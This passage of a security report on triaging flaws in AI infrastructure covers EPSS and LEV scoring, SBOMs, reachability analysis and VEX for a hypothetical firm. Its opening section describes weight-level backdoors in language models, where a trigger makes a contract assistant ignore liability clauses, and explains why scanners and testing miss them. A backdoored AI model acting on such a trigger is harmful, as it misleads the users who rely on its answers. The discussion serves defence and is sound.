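A model with a backdoor in its weights behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called a trigger, and then gives the output the attacker chose. Pellworth's contract assistant, for example, might ignore a liability clause whenever the contract contains a certain phrase. The model could be stored in an ordinary safetensors file with no code in it.

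ModelShield and RE-MOAT wouldn't detect a backdoor that only makes the model give wrong answers, because a wrong answer doesn't open a file, start a program or contact a server. Some scanners can find a backdoor that adds a separate branch to the model's calculations, and Protect AI looks for these in several formats. This kind of check misses a backdoor spread across the model's ordinary weights, because there is no separate branch to find.

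Such a backdoor doesn't fit the distinction between exploited and latent flaws. It normally has no CVE or KEV listing, and there is no patch, so the team has to replace or retrain the model. An attack may leave no recognizable trace. The logs would show an ordinary request followed by a wrong answer, and models without backdoors give wrong answers too. A lack of reported attacks is therefore almost no evidence that a model is safe.

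Testing can measure how reliable a model is on ordinary inputs. Suppose Pellworth tests a model on 3,000 randomly chosen contracts and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so Pellworth can be fairly confident that the rate on similar contracts is below 0.1%. But an attacker would choose a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary contracts, so the result is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

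Testing every possible trigger isn't practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) allows 50,000³ = 125 trillion three-token sequences, which would take about 4,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. Smarter searches may find some triggers much sooner, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has none. Pellworth can reduce the possible damage by having a lawyer check important results.

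### What model signing proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of its files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files are the ones the key's holder signed. The check would reveal a file altered on a mirror site or in a company's cache. It could also expose an impostor, if users knew to expect a signature from OpenAI and the copied repository didn't have one.

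A valid signature doesn't show that the model is harmless, that its publisher is honest or that nobody has stolen the key. LiteLLM's malicious October release had a valid signature because the attacker controlled the process that produced it. A publisher can also unknowingly sign a model built from a backdoored one. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from flagged models.

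### Moving a model from a notebook to production

Pellworth's notebook server holds a key to the training data, so it is a bad place to load an unknown model for the first time. A researcher should start on a quarantine machine, which has no credentials and no access to the company network or the internet. What the researcher finds there decides what happens next:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
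| Safetensors weights from the expected publisher, with no scripts or warnings | Load it on the notebook server |
| A pickle file that loads in weights-only mode on PyTorch 2.6.0 or later | Convert it to safetensors in quarantine and use the converted copy |
| A pickle file that the weights-only mode rejects | Keep it in quarantine until someone has checked the functions it needs |
| A custom script | Keep it in quarantine until someone has read the script, then allow only that version |
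| A scanner warning | Keep it in quarantine until someone has found the cause |
| A false publisher name, a file far too small for the model or an unexplained command or connection | Reject it |

If someone has already loaded a malicious model on the notebook server, Pellworth should respond as it would to a malicious package.

When Pellworth moves a model to production, it should copy the exact files it tested and compare their hashes. If it downloads the model again, it could get a version that the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, has since changed. Pellworth should also test the model on the work it will do for customers, because a researcher's trial may have covered very different tasks. Someone should review the loading code for protections that the researcher turned off, because a setting that seemed acceptable for one experiment can easily reach production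 when an engineer copies code from the notebook.

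## How likely is an attack when none has been reported?

Attackers will probably never use most latent flaws, so a team has to estimate which ones they will use next. Two public formulas can help. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. LEV, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate whether attackers have already exploited it. Neither covers a malicious package or model that has no CVE.

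### How EPSS works

EPSS gives each published CVE a new score every day. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* defines the score as the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity in the next 30 days. Each flaw also has a percentile, which ranks it against other flaws. Most flaws score very low, so a flaw with a modest probability can rank high. Bitsight's *CVE-2025-34291 Details* lists a score of 11.62%, in the 94th percentile, for the Langflow flaw that works through a malicious web page.

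Failed attempts to exploit a flaw count, as they do in CISA's definition. A flaw that attackers try everywhere can therefore score high even if every machine they target has the fix.

SANS Internet Storm Center describes the model as gradient-boosted, meaning it adds up the results of many small decision trees. It has about 1,400 inputs, including exploit databases, repositories of proof-of-concept code, threat reports and NVD's data on each flaw. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, a 2026 paper, points out that outsiders don't know exactly what goes into a score, and argues that scores favor flaws that security products commonly detect.

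According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), the maintainers train the model to fit its estimates to records of attacks. A small number of security monitoring companies supply these records, which cover attacks that their sensors detected on customers' networks.

The EPSS maintainers train the model on past attacks but don't give it a flaw's own attack history as an input. When they tried doing so, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without recorded attacks, because it treated those flaws as never having been attacked. That would have made EPSS useless for latent flaws. Without that history, a flaw can have a low score while attackers are using it, so the maintainers tell users to trust evidence of exploitation over the score.

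### How accurate is the current version?

Version 5 of EPSS went live on June 15, 2026, and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which generates the scores for FIRST, tested how well version 5 ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May. The company sells faster access to the scores, so an outside test would be useful.

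A ranking score doesn't show how much work a team would save. For that, the maintainers use three other measures. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule tells a team to fix, efficiency is the share of those fixes that address an attacked flaw, and coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the team would fix. The version 5 announcement gives none of these, but Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two rules on about 239,000 CVEs:

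| Rule | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7%, or about 121,000 flaws | 6% | 74.6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS version 4 scores | 6%, or about 14,000 flaws | 47% | About the same |

EPSS cuts the work to about an eighth with little loss of coverage, but both rules miss about a quarter of the attacked flaws. For EPSS, that is roughly 2,500 of the 225,000 flaws below the cutoff, or one in 90, based on rounded percentages. A low score makes an attack unlikely, but a company with several hundred low-scoring flaws can expect attackers to exploit a few of them somewhere.

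*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* is more critical of EPSS. The 2025 study looked up monthly EPSS scores for all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's KEV catalog. Fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The missing scores are a serious limitation, because EPSS provides no warning of a flaw that attackers exploit before it has a CVE.

The 50% threshold is a harsh test, though. If a hundred flaws each score 10% and attackers use ten of them, the scores were right, but all ten would count as failures under this test. The study also ended in December 2024, before version 4 was released.

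*Ties at the Top* (2026) compared EPSS with CVSS when a team can fix only a set number of flaws. Among flaws that CISA listed early, EPSS caught more than CVSS in one group and the same number in another. This supports EPSS only modestly, because the two groups are only part of the comparison.

Teams that keep a history of scores should also record which version of the model produced each one. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-33913* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.05% to 0.29% on June 15, the day version 5 replaced the previous model. The rise probably reflects the new model rather than new interest from attackers.

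An EPSS score is also not the probability that a particular company will be attacked. Tenable's *EPSS shows strong performance in predicting exploits* reports that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws are tried against more than one organization in ten. If a flaw scores 20% and attackers would try it on a tenth of organizations, an average organization's chance of being attacked is about 2%. The risk is higher than average for an AI gateway on the public internet and lower for a server on a private network.

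### How much warning did EPSS give about Langflow?

The Langflow flaws are a useful test because the dates of the first known attacks are public.

| Flaw | CVE published | First known attack | EPSS before the attack | EPSS afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | March 20, 2026 | March 18, 2026 | None | 23.2% on May 22, 24.7% on June 5, 96.4% on November 11 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | December 5, 2025 | By January 23, 2026 | Possibly 11.6% | 34.8% on June 11, 39.3% on June 13 |

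EPSS gave no warning of attacks through CVE-2026-33017 because there was no CVE record to score when they began. GCVE dates the record to March 20, two days after the first attack.

The later scores are also low for a flaw known to be exploited. cvelogic still listed it at about 25% in June, more than two months after CISA had confirmed exploitation. This fits the model's design, which doesn't take a flaw's attack history into account. The score GCVE stored on June 19 was already 98.4%, so most of the later rise happened within two weeks, around the release of version 5. The new model probably caused much of it.

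For CVE-2025-34291, the score could have given at most seven weeks' warning, between the CVE's publication and VulnCheck's listing. Bitsight gives a score of 11.62% without a date. If it comes from those seven weeks, a team that fixed everything above 10% would have acted in time, but a team with a 50% threshold would have ignored the flaw. cvelogic's *CVE-2025-34291* (2025) shows that the score was still below 40% in mid-June, three weeks after CISA listed the flaw. The score then seems to have dropped under version 5, since GCVE's copy of it is 25.2%.

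In a similar, older case, CVE-2025-3248 became public on April 7, 2025, and attackers were using it by April 12, so EPSS could have given at most five days' warning. OpenCVE's *CVE 2025 3248* (2025) records an EPSS score of 93% that July, when CISA's catalog already listed the flaw as exploited.

EPSS seems more useful for choosing among hundreds of older flaws than for reacting to a new flaw in a popular AI tool. For the new flaw, a team has to judge from the advisory whether someone could attack the server without logging in.

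### The LEV formula

Mell and Spring proposed LEV in May 2025 in a white paper numbered CSWP 41. It divides the time since a flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and combines the scores:

LEV(*v*, *d*₀, *d*ₙ) ≥ 1 − ∏ [1 − epss(*v*, *d*ᵢ) × weight(*d*ᵢ, *d*ₙ, 30)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | The vulnerability |
| *d*₀ | The first date on which *v* has an EPSS score |
| *d*ₙ | The date of the calculation, usually today |
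| *d*ᵢ | The first day of a window: *d*₀ and every thirtieth day after it, up to *d*ₙ |
| epss(*v*, *d*ᵢ) | The EPSS score of *v* on that day |
| weight(*d*ᵢ, *d*ₙ, 30) | The length of the window in days divided by 30, which is 1 except when the last window is incomplete |
| ∏ | Multiply the bracketed terms for all the windows |

Each bracket is the chance that nobody sees an attack in one window. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that nobody sees one in any window, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that someone sees at least one.

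Suppose a flaw in a model library has a seemingly negligible score of 2% at the start of each of twelve successive monthly windows. The chance of no attack in a given window is 0.98, so LEV, the chance that the flaw has been exploited at least once during the year, is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%.

Mell and Spring give a real example, CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin. Its score never went above 16% in 20 windows and was 6% or less in most, yet its LEV is 70%. The last window covered only 21 days, so its score of 8% counts as 8% × 21/30 = 5.6%.

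LEV is less useful for new flaws. If CVE-2026-33017 had kept an EPSS score of 24% from its publication until June 5, its LEV on that day would have been about 51%, even though CISA had already confirmed exploitation in March.

### Are the time windows independent?

Multiplying the brackets treats the windows as independent, so a month without attacks doesn't change the chance of an attack in the next. But attackers who have a working exploit tend to keep using it, and a flaw they have ignored for a year may be one they can't use.

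Suppose, as an extreme case, that a score of 2% means attackers use the same two of every hundred such flaws every month and never touch the other 98. The chance that attackers have used a given flaw is then 2% after one window and still 2% after twelve. The same scores can therefore imply a chance of anywhere from 2% to 21.5% after twelve windows, depending on how strongly one month's attacks predict the next month's.

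Mell and Spring acknowledge that the formula could amplify small errors if its independence assumption is wrong. They still call the result a lower bound, because past attacks make further attacks more likely and EPSS doesn't account for them. This argument isn't convincing, because each bracket should be the chance of a month without attacks given that the earlier months had none, and a long period without attacks makes another such month more likely. LEV may therefore be too high. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV*, an online guide for security teams, also rejects both the independence assumption and the argument for a lower bound.

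The guide also describes a problem with LEV2, a variant that divides each score by 30 to get a daily probability. This works for small scores but underestimates large ones. A score of 50% becomes 1.67% a day, which compounds to only 39.6% over 30 days.

### What LEV can be used for

Mell and Spring say their formula's margin of error is unknown, because testing it would require data on when attackers first used each flaw, and that data isn't public. They also warn against using LEV in place of a list of exploited flaws. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 10% would contain less than 60% of CISA's catalog.

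LEV's estimates for whole groups of flaws also depend on the flaws' age and the version of EPSS. For 66,125 CVEs published since March 2023, LEV implies that about 1,006, or 1.5%, had been exploited by January 2025. For all CVEs, the figure is 14.6%. Older flaws have had more time to be exploited, but many of their EPSS scores are missing or come from less accurate versions.

LEV is better used to find flaws that deserve investigation. Several hundred flaws had an LEV close to 100%, and many were not on the lists of exploited flaws that Mell and Spring checked. Some of these may have been exploited without the lists' maintainers knowing. Others may have attracted only automated attempts against machines that already had the fix.

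Mell and Spring also suggest ranking each flaw by the highest of its EPSS score, its LEV, and, if it is on a list of exploited flaws, 100%. Risk Based Prioritization objects that this mixes the past with the future, since attackers may have stopped using a flaw they once exploited. For triage it is better to keep the numbers separate. EPSS helps a team decide what to fix next, while a high LEV is a reason to look for signs of an earlier attack.

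### The combined risk of many small flaws

The same arithmetic applies to many flaws in one month. Suppose Pellworth's gateway has forty latent flaws, each with an EPSS score of 1%. If attacks on them are independent, the chance that attackers somewhere will exploit at least one in the next 30 days is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

Attacks on different flaws are often related. An attacker who has learned how Langflow works can use several of its flaws, as one did on VulnCheck's decoy, and the LiteLLM attackers combined a flaw in the gateway with one in Starlette. Such links lower the chance of any attack at all but make several attacks at once more likely:

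| Pattern of attacks | Chance of at least one attacked flaw | Number attacked if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Forty independent flaws | 33.1% | Usually one |
| Four groups of ten, where attackers use a whole group or none of it | 3.9% | Ten or more |
| All forty or none | 1% | Forty |

All three cases average 0.4 attacked flaws a month. The true pattern is probably between the first two. So when attackers start using one flaw in a product, a team should raise its estimate of the chance of attack on the product's other flaws, even if their EPSS scores haven't changed.

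### Why there is so little data on AI packages

EPSS, like the lists of exploited flaws, depends on sensors that detect only the attacks they are programmed to recognize. AI tools are often less common than the software that security companies watch most closely. Bitsight's figures for CVE-2025-34291 imply only 37 observations worldwide, 16 of them in the United States. Attacks on a rarely used model library could easily go unrecorded, and EPSS's training data would then omit them.

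Descriptions of the flaws are also incomplete. In 2026, NIST decided to add details only to priority CVEs, which is a particular problem for latent flaws. Flaws in CISA's catalog get priority, so the details may arrive only after attackers have used a flaw, when a prediction is no longer needed. The effect on EPSS may be limited, because versions 4 and later use the CVE record's own data when NVD's is missing. *Ties at the Top* found that most of the CVSS scores it used already came from organizations other than NVD, and it could not establish any effect of NIST's decision.

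CISA publishes assessments of some flaws, including whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control they would gain. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, counted such data for only 45.8% of CVEs in June 2026. Teams have to assess the rest themselves or buy the data from a company such as VulnCheck, which says it covers 90%. Garrity's count is for all software, and coverage of AI packages could be higher or lower.

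An existing assessment may also be out of date. On April 8, 2025, CISA recorded the exploitation of Langflow's CVE-2025-3248 as "none". By April 12, VulnCheck had listed the flaw as exploited, but CISA's entry didn't change to "active" until May 5. A team that relied on CISA's data would have classed an exploited flaw as latent for more than three weeks.

### How soon do attacks follow disclosure?

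Attackers reached Langflow and LMDeploy within a day of disclosure. In The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), Sysdig calls attacks within hours "the norm rather than the exception" for critical flaws in popular open-source tools. Sysdig's evidence comes from flaws that it chose to watch, however, and VulnCheck's broader list shows a much wider range. These are the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026:

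| First evidence of exploitation | Share of the 495 flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE was published | 23% |
| Later in the first month | About 15% |
| Between one month and one year | About 32% |
| After more than a year | 30% |

More than 60% of these flaws went at least a month without known exploitation. The table includes only flaws that attackers eventually exploited, and its dates can be later than the attacks.

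Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws. Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits target flaws at least five years old. According to GCVE, honeypots were still recording attempts to exploit CVE-2025-3248 in late October 2026, eighteen months after its disclosure.

### What AI changes

AI can help an attacker find a new flaw or write an exploit for a known one. Help with writing exploits matters more for latent flaws, because somebody has already found and described them.

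The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If other models develop similar abilities, the time between an advisory and a working attack should shrink further.

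According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders therefore need the same measures as before, but have less time to apply them. The finding covers attacks in general and doesn't measure how much sooner attackers now exploit a new CVE.

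AI may also make EPSS less reliable, because published exploit code is an important input to the model. If an attacker uses AI to write an exploit privately in an afternoon, that code is never published and EPSS can't take it into account. The first attackers to exploit CVE-2026-33017 did so before anyone had posted an exploit on GitHub, though nobody has shown that they used AI. A ranking does become more useful as the list of flaws grows, and Empirical Security notes that Anthropic has recommended EPSS to teams facing a surge of AI-discovered flaws.

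### How long does a "latent" label last?

EPSS gives a rough answer for a flaw whose score stays constant. If the score is *p* and the windows are independent, the chance of exploitation reaches 50% after 30 × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) days:

| EPSS score | Time until exploitation is as likely as not |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 years |
| 2% | 2.8 years |
| 10% | 6.5 months |
| 25% | 72 days |
| 50% | 30 days |

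For most flaws, the "latent" label is likely to stay correct for years, and even longer if a month without attacks makes another more likely. But scores can change suddenly, and the calculation is no use in the first days after disclosure, when a flaw may not have a score yet and may not stay latent for long (CVE-2026-33017 was latent for about 20 hours).

A team should therefore record the date of its last check beside the word "latent". Pellworth could recheck the flaws in its gateway every day, since EPSS scores change daily and attackers can connect to the gateway from anywhere. When an advisory describes a new way to get into the gateway without logging in, Pellworth should act without waiting for a score or a listing.

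## Can the flaw be reached in one's own system?

A listing in CISA's catalog or a high EPSS score concerns attacks on other people's machines. The same attack may fail on a team's own system, depending on how that system uses the flawed code. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) manually checked 113 alerts from two popular scanners on 16 open-source projects. They confirmed only 9. Most of the other 104 were false alarms because the project never used the vulnerable code.

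A team can check a flaw by asking six questions in order, and a reliable "no" to any of them ends the check.

| Question | Usual tool | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Is the component installed? | SBOM or package scanner | Misses libraries bundled inside other packages |
| Is the version affected? | Vulnerability database | Flags old versions that already have the fix |
| Does the program load it? | Runtime monitoring | Misses code that only rare requests load |
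| Does anything call the vulnerable function? | Static call graph | Misses indirect calls |
| Can untrusted input get to it? | Data-flow analysis, or a person reading the code | Misses unusual routes, and takes a long time |
| Does the configuration allow the attack? | A person reading the settings | Goes out of date when someone changes a setting |

### Finding the component and its version

An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends that it cover every component, including transitive dependencies, and that producers generate a new one for each build. A recipient should then be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list.

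Many dependency lists are too incomplete for checking whether a flaw can be reached. Zhou and colleagues tried two software bill of materials (SBOM) tools on gym, OpenAI's reinforcement learning library. Its requirements file names 15 packages, but both tools found only 5 because they skipped every package not pinned to an exact version. When the researchers generated a lockfile first, both tools found 32 dependencies.

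A lockfile doesn't list compiled code inside a package, though. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages bundle compiled libraries from other projects, but these affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies. FFmpeg's decoder library is in 53 of the packages, and 51 of those copies were compiled from source. A common bundling tool, auditwheel, can now write an SBOM, but the SBOM lists only libraries copied from operating-system packages. A team that searched such SBOMs for CVE-2025-9951, the decoder flaw behind the vLLM attack, could therefore find nothing and wrongly conclude that its system was safe.

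Version numbers can also cause false alarms. Linux distributions often backport security fixes, adding them to an old release without adopting the new version. Scanners that check only the original project's version number will flag the fixed copy as vulnerable. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested four existing tools on bundled libraries and found that at most 33% of the flaws each tool reported were present.

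The researchers' tool, PyXSieve, raised no false alarms and found 99.5% of the flaws. This result is partly circular, because the "correct" answer for 188 of the 217 test files came from PyXSieve's own matching method. In a separate, more convincing check, the tool identified the right version for all 97 libraries whose origin the researchers had established by hand.

### Component lists for models and datasets

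In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines for an "SBOM for AI", written by CISA and six other national agencies with the European Commission. They add seven groups of information to the ordinary SBOM. Four of them bear directly on triage:

- **Models:** the producer, a hash of the model file, the model it was fine-tuned from and the kinds of input it accepts
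- **Datasets:** the origin, a hash and how sensitive the data is
- **Infrastructure:** the libraries, frameworks and runtime environments needed to run the system
- **Security properties:** the protections in use and a link to information about known vulnerabilities

With these records, a company that learned of a malicious model could search every machine for its hash and for models fine-tuned from it. The dataset entries could show which development machines hold customer records. For the vLLM flaw, the input types would help a team quickly find the servers whose models accept video.

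The guidelines don't cover every setting that matters. For example, whether an attacker can use vLLM's CVE-2026-41523 depends on whether Python runs in optimized mode, and the guidelines have no separate field for that. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops, according to its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

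### How static reachability analysis works

A program may load only part of an installed package. In one Ruby project, the scanners reported ten flaws in a library called activesupport, nearly all of them in code for handling web requests. Zhou and colleagues found that the project never imported the vulnerable parts.

Static analysis checks whether a program can reach a vulnerable function, without running the program. A tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and follows the calls from the points where the program can begin. If it finds no path to the vulnerable function, it reports the function as unreachable.

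The tool also needs the name of the vulnerable function. The Go vulnerability database has a field for this, but most advisories for other languages give the name only in ordinary text, if at all. This makes the check harder to automate for Python.

| Study | Sample | Alerts removed | Real flaws wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, four languages | 113 alerts in 16 projects, 4 of them in Python | 71 (63%) | None of the 9 confirmed |
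| Zhou and colleagues, Go | 121 alerts in 12 projects | 90 (74%) | Not measured |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 3,831 Python packages that require a vulnerable version of another package | 3,519 (92%) | Not measured |

The first result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers often began their manual check by searching for uses of the vulnerable function, much as the filter they were testing does. Both could therefore miss the same indirect call.

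The 92% figure depends heavily on one package, the image library Pillow. Of the 3,831 packages, 3,424 required a vulnerable version of Pillow, and only 104 of those could reach the flaw. Among the other 407 packages, 208 could reach the flaw in their dependency, so the analysis removed only 49% of those alerts. A team that depends on a video library shouldn't expect the analysis to remove nine alerts in ten. For the FFmpeg flaw, 57 of the 107 packages that required a vulnerable version of the video package av could reach the vulnerable function.

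### How often is "unreachable" wrong?

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested this on two small Python programs. They analysed the programs with Joern, a code-analysis tool, then ran them and recorded which functions executed.

| Program | Functions judged unreachable | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 123 | 113 |
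| Sublist3r, which finds a website's subdomains | 24 | 19 |

Five security warnings were in functions that Joern's graph marked unreachable, but all five functions ran. These error rates don't apply to Python programs in general, because the researchers chose two programs where Joern disagreed with a handmade call graph. They also tested only one tool. But the errors weren't confined to strange test cases, because asciinema's own test script ran 86 of the 113 functions.

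A few missing calls caused much of the error. asciinema stores the code for each command in a variable and calls it later through that variable. Joern didn't follow these calls, so everything below them looked unreachable. Restoring four calls made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

AI software has several features that cause similar problems:

- **Dynamic imports.** A program can choose a module by name while it is running. With trust_remote_code on, Transformers can even run a script that arrives with the model, which may not have existed when someone analyzed the program.
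- **Compiled extensions.** A Python call graph normally stops where Python calls compiled code. Following a video from vLLM into FFmpeg requires a second graph for the compiled library and a way to join the two.
- **Plug-ins.** A framework can call a plug-in's functions although no line of the program names them. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found this in oauthenticator, a login component for shared notebook servers. The analysis marked the code with the flaw CVE-2026-33175 unreachable because a framework calls it automatically.

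Alexopoulos and colleagues joined the Python and compiled call graphs, but they built the Python part with a tool called PyCG. In an earlier test on 39 projects, PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the calls that happened. Many of the missing calls were to Python's built-in types, which matter less here, but their study probably still missed some packages that can reach a flaw.

A tool can report "unknown" when its graph looks incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried such a rule, which corrected 62 of asciinema's 113 wrong verdicts but none of the five involving security warnings. *CAPE* (2026) describes a triage tool and shows part of the call graph of the AI assistant OpenClaw. It instead treats a component that no path reaches as not exploitable. The evidence from asciinema and Sublist3r is a strong reason not to make that assumption for Python.

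Runtime observation avoids the problem of missing calls by recording which code runs. A vulnerable function that runs is reachable, but one that doesn't run may still be reachable by a request nobody sent during the recording. Attackers are likely to send requests that ordinary users never do, so a week of normal traffic is weak evidence that the code is safe.

### Can an attacker's input get there?

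A reachable function may still be useless to an attacker who can't control its input or turn on the feature that uses it. *SCARVA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for this kind of analysis, gives MongoDB as an example. The database contains vulnerable code from the compression library Brotli, and a call graph shows a path to that code, but the default configuration never selects it.

The line in LiteLLM's settings that blocks the SQL injection attack has the same effect. Checking for such conditions is hard to automate because the call graph doesn't contain them. Tracing an attacker's data through every program in a package registry is also too slow, so large studies usually check only for a call to the vulnerable function.

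### What a VEX statement records

VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a machine-readable way to publish the result of the check. A statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". There are five standard reasons for "not affected", shown here with the FFmpeg decoder flaw as an example:

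| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The component is not present | The product doesn't contain FFmpeg |
| The vulnerable code is not present | The producer compiled FFmpeg without that decoder |
| The vulnerable code is not in the execution path | The product never calls the decoder |
| An adversary cannot control the vulnerable code | The decoder opens only a video that comes with the product |
| Inline mitigations already exist | The product itself always rejects the malicious input first |

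The first two reasons usually last longest, because they hold until someone changes the software. How reliable the third is depends on the analysis behind it.

CISA recommends VEX to avoid unnecessary work when a trusted source has found that a flaw poses no real risk. Zhou and colleagues object that VEX only moves the analysis from the customer to the producer. That can still save a lot of effort, since one producer can check a flaw for thousands of customers. But if the producer relied on an incomplete call graph, all of those customers would receive the same mistake.

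The producer also doesn't know each customer's setup. vLLM's maintainers can't see which models a company serves, so they couldn't truthfully mark an old version "not affected" for everyone. But Pellworth could make that statement for its own text-only server.

### Starlette's CVE-2026-48710

Starlette handles web requests for FastAPI, a popular framework for Python services. Many AI servers use FastAPI, so their operators have Starlette installed without having chosen it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) dates the public record of the flaw to May 26, 2026, and lists versions before 1.0.1 as affected. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin describes reporting the flaw in February, at about the same time as the security company X41 D-Sec.

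GitLab's copy of the project's advisory attributes the flaw to two ways of reading a web address. Starlette decides which function to run from the path in the request, but it builds request.url partly from the Host header, which the sender controls. Suppose a server requires a login for /admin but not for /health. An attacker can request /admin with a malformed Host header that makes request.url appear to be for /health. A login check that reads request.url then allows the request, and Starlette runs the /admin function.

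The vulnerable code is therefore easy to reach, but the harm depends on what the application does with the result. Corgea, a security company, lists two conditions:

- The application uses request.url to make a security decision.
- The server receives requests directly, or through a proxy that passes on malformed Host headers.

A call graph can show that a program reads request.url, but someone still has to find out whether a login check depends on it. The graph also doesn't show whether a proxy in front of the server blocks the attack.

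Version checks can also flag packages that are already fixed. Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* lists fixed packages based on Starlette 0.26.1 and 0.46.1, and a scanner that looks for anything below 1.0.1 would flag both.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* rates the flaw moderate, but the flaw is in the KEV catalog, and attackers have combined it with LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42271 to get past the login. A moderate flaw in a shared web library can therefore make an attack on an AI gateway possible.

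### The vLLM video flaw

GitHub's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory for CVE-2026-22778, confirms that the attack needs a server with a video model. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The official CVE record listed exploitation as "none" on February 3, the day after the advisory came out. Red Hat said the flaw could affect three of its AI products and rated it critical, higher than the other flaw, even though there is stronger evidence of attacks on the other one.

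Suppose Pellworth runs an old Starlette release on its public gateway and vLLM 0.13.0 behind it, with no proxy in front of the gateway:

| Question | Starlette flaw on the gateway | Video flaw on the vLLM server |
|---|---|---|
| Installed? | Yes, through FastAPI | Yes |
| Affected version? | Yes | Yes |
| Loaded? | Whenever the gateway starts | The video decoder may not be |
| Vulnerable code called? | Yes, when the gateway reads request.url | No, the model accepts only text |
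| Can untrusted input get there? | Yes, anyone can set the Host header | No, a customer's video has no route to the decoder |
| Does configuration allow it? | Yes | No, as long as the model accepts only text |
| Decision | Update immediately | Include it in the next routine update |

The "no" answers for vLLM are sound, but they depend on the model. If an engineer replaced the model with one that accepts video, customers could send input to the decoder, even though the packages and the scanner's alert would be unchanged.

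### Is filtering worth the risk?

Critics of reachability filtering argue that an unreachable flaw can become reachable whenever the code or configuration changes. A developer can call a new function, a plug-in can load another library, or an operator can turn on a feature. A team that has closed the alert may never look at it again.

Filtering does save time. If each of Zhou and colleagues' 113 alerts took half an hour to investigate, removing 71 would save about 35 hours. The risk depends on how many real flaws the filter misses. Two earlier studies that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite suggest a range. In one, static analysis alone would have missed about 12% of the reachable flaws, and in the other, on JavaScript packages, a tool missed 48%. If a filter removed the same 71 false alarms and missed real flaws at those rates, the results would be:

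| Real flaws missed | Chance that a dismissed alert is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 1.5% |
| 48% | 5.7% |

Before any filtering, 8% of the alerts were real. If a filter misses 12% of real flaws, an alert it dismisses is much less likely to be real than an average one, but the difference is small if the filter misses 48%.

This supports using reachability analysis to decide the order of work, while keeping open the alerts it dismisses. The analysis is most useful for latent flaws on machines that outsiders can't connect to, where a mistake is less likely to cause immediate harm. For an exploited flaw on a public server, installing the update is usually quicker than proving that the server doesn't need it. Under US federal rules, deadlines depend partly on public exposure, which is much easier to check than a call graph.

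Teams can also reduce the risk of outdated verdicts by recording the condition each one depends on. If the condition is in the code, they can repeat the analysis whenever they generate a new SBOM. That wouldn't catch a change of model, which may not involve a new build. Until Pellworth updates vLLM, it should therefore use a startup check that blocks models that accept video from loading on any version before 0.14.1.

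## When is a flaw in staging or development as urgent as one in production?

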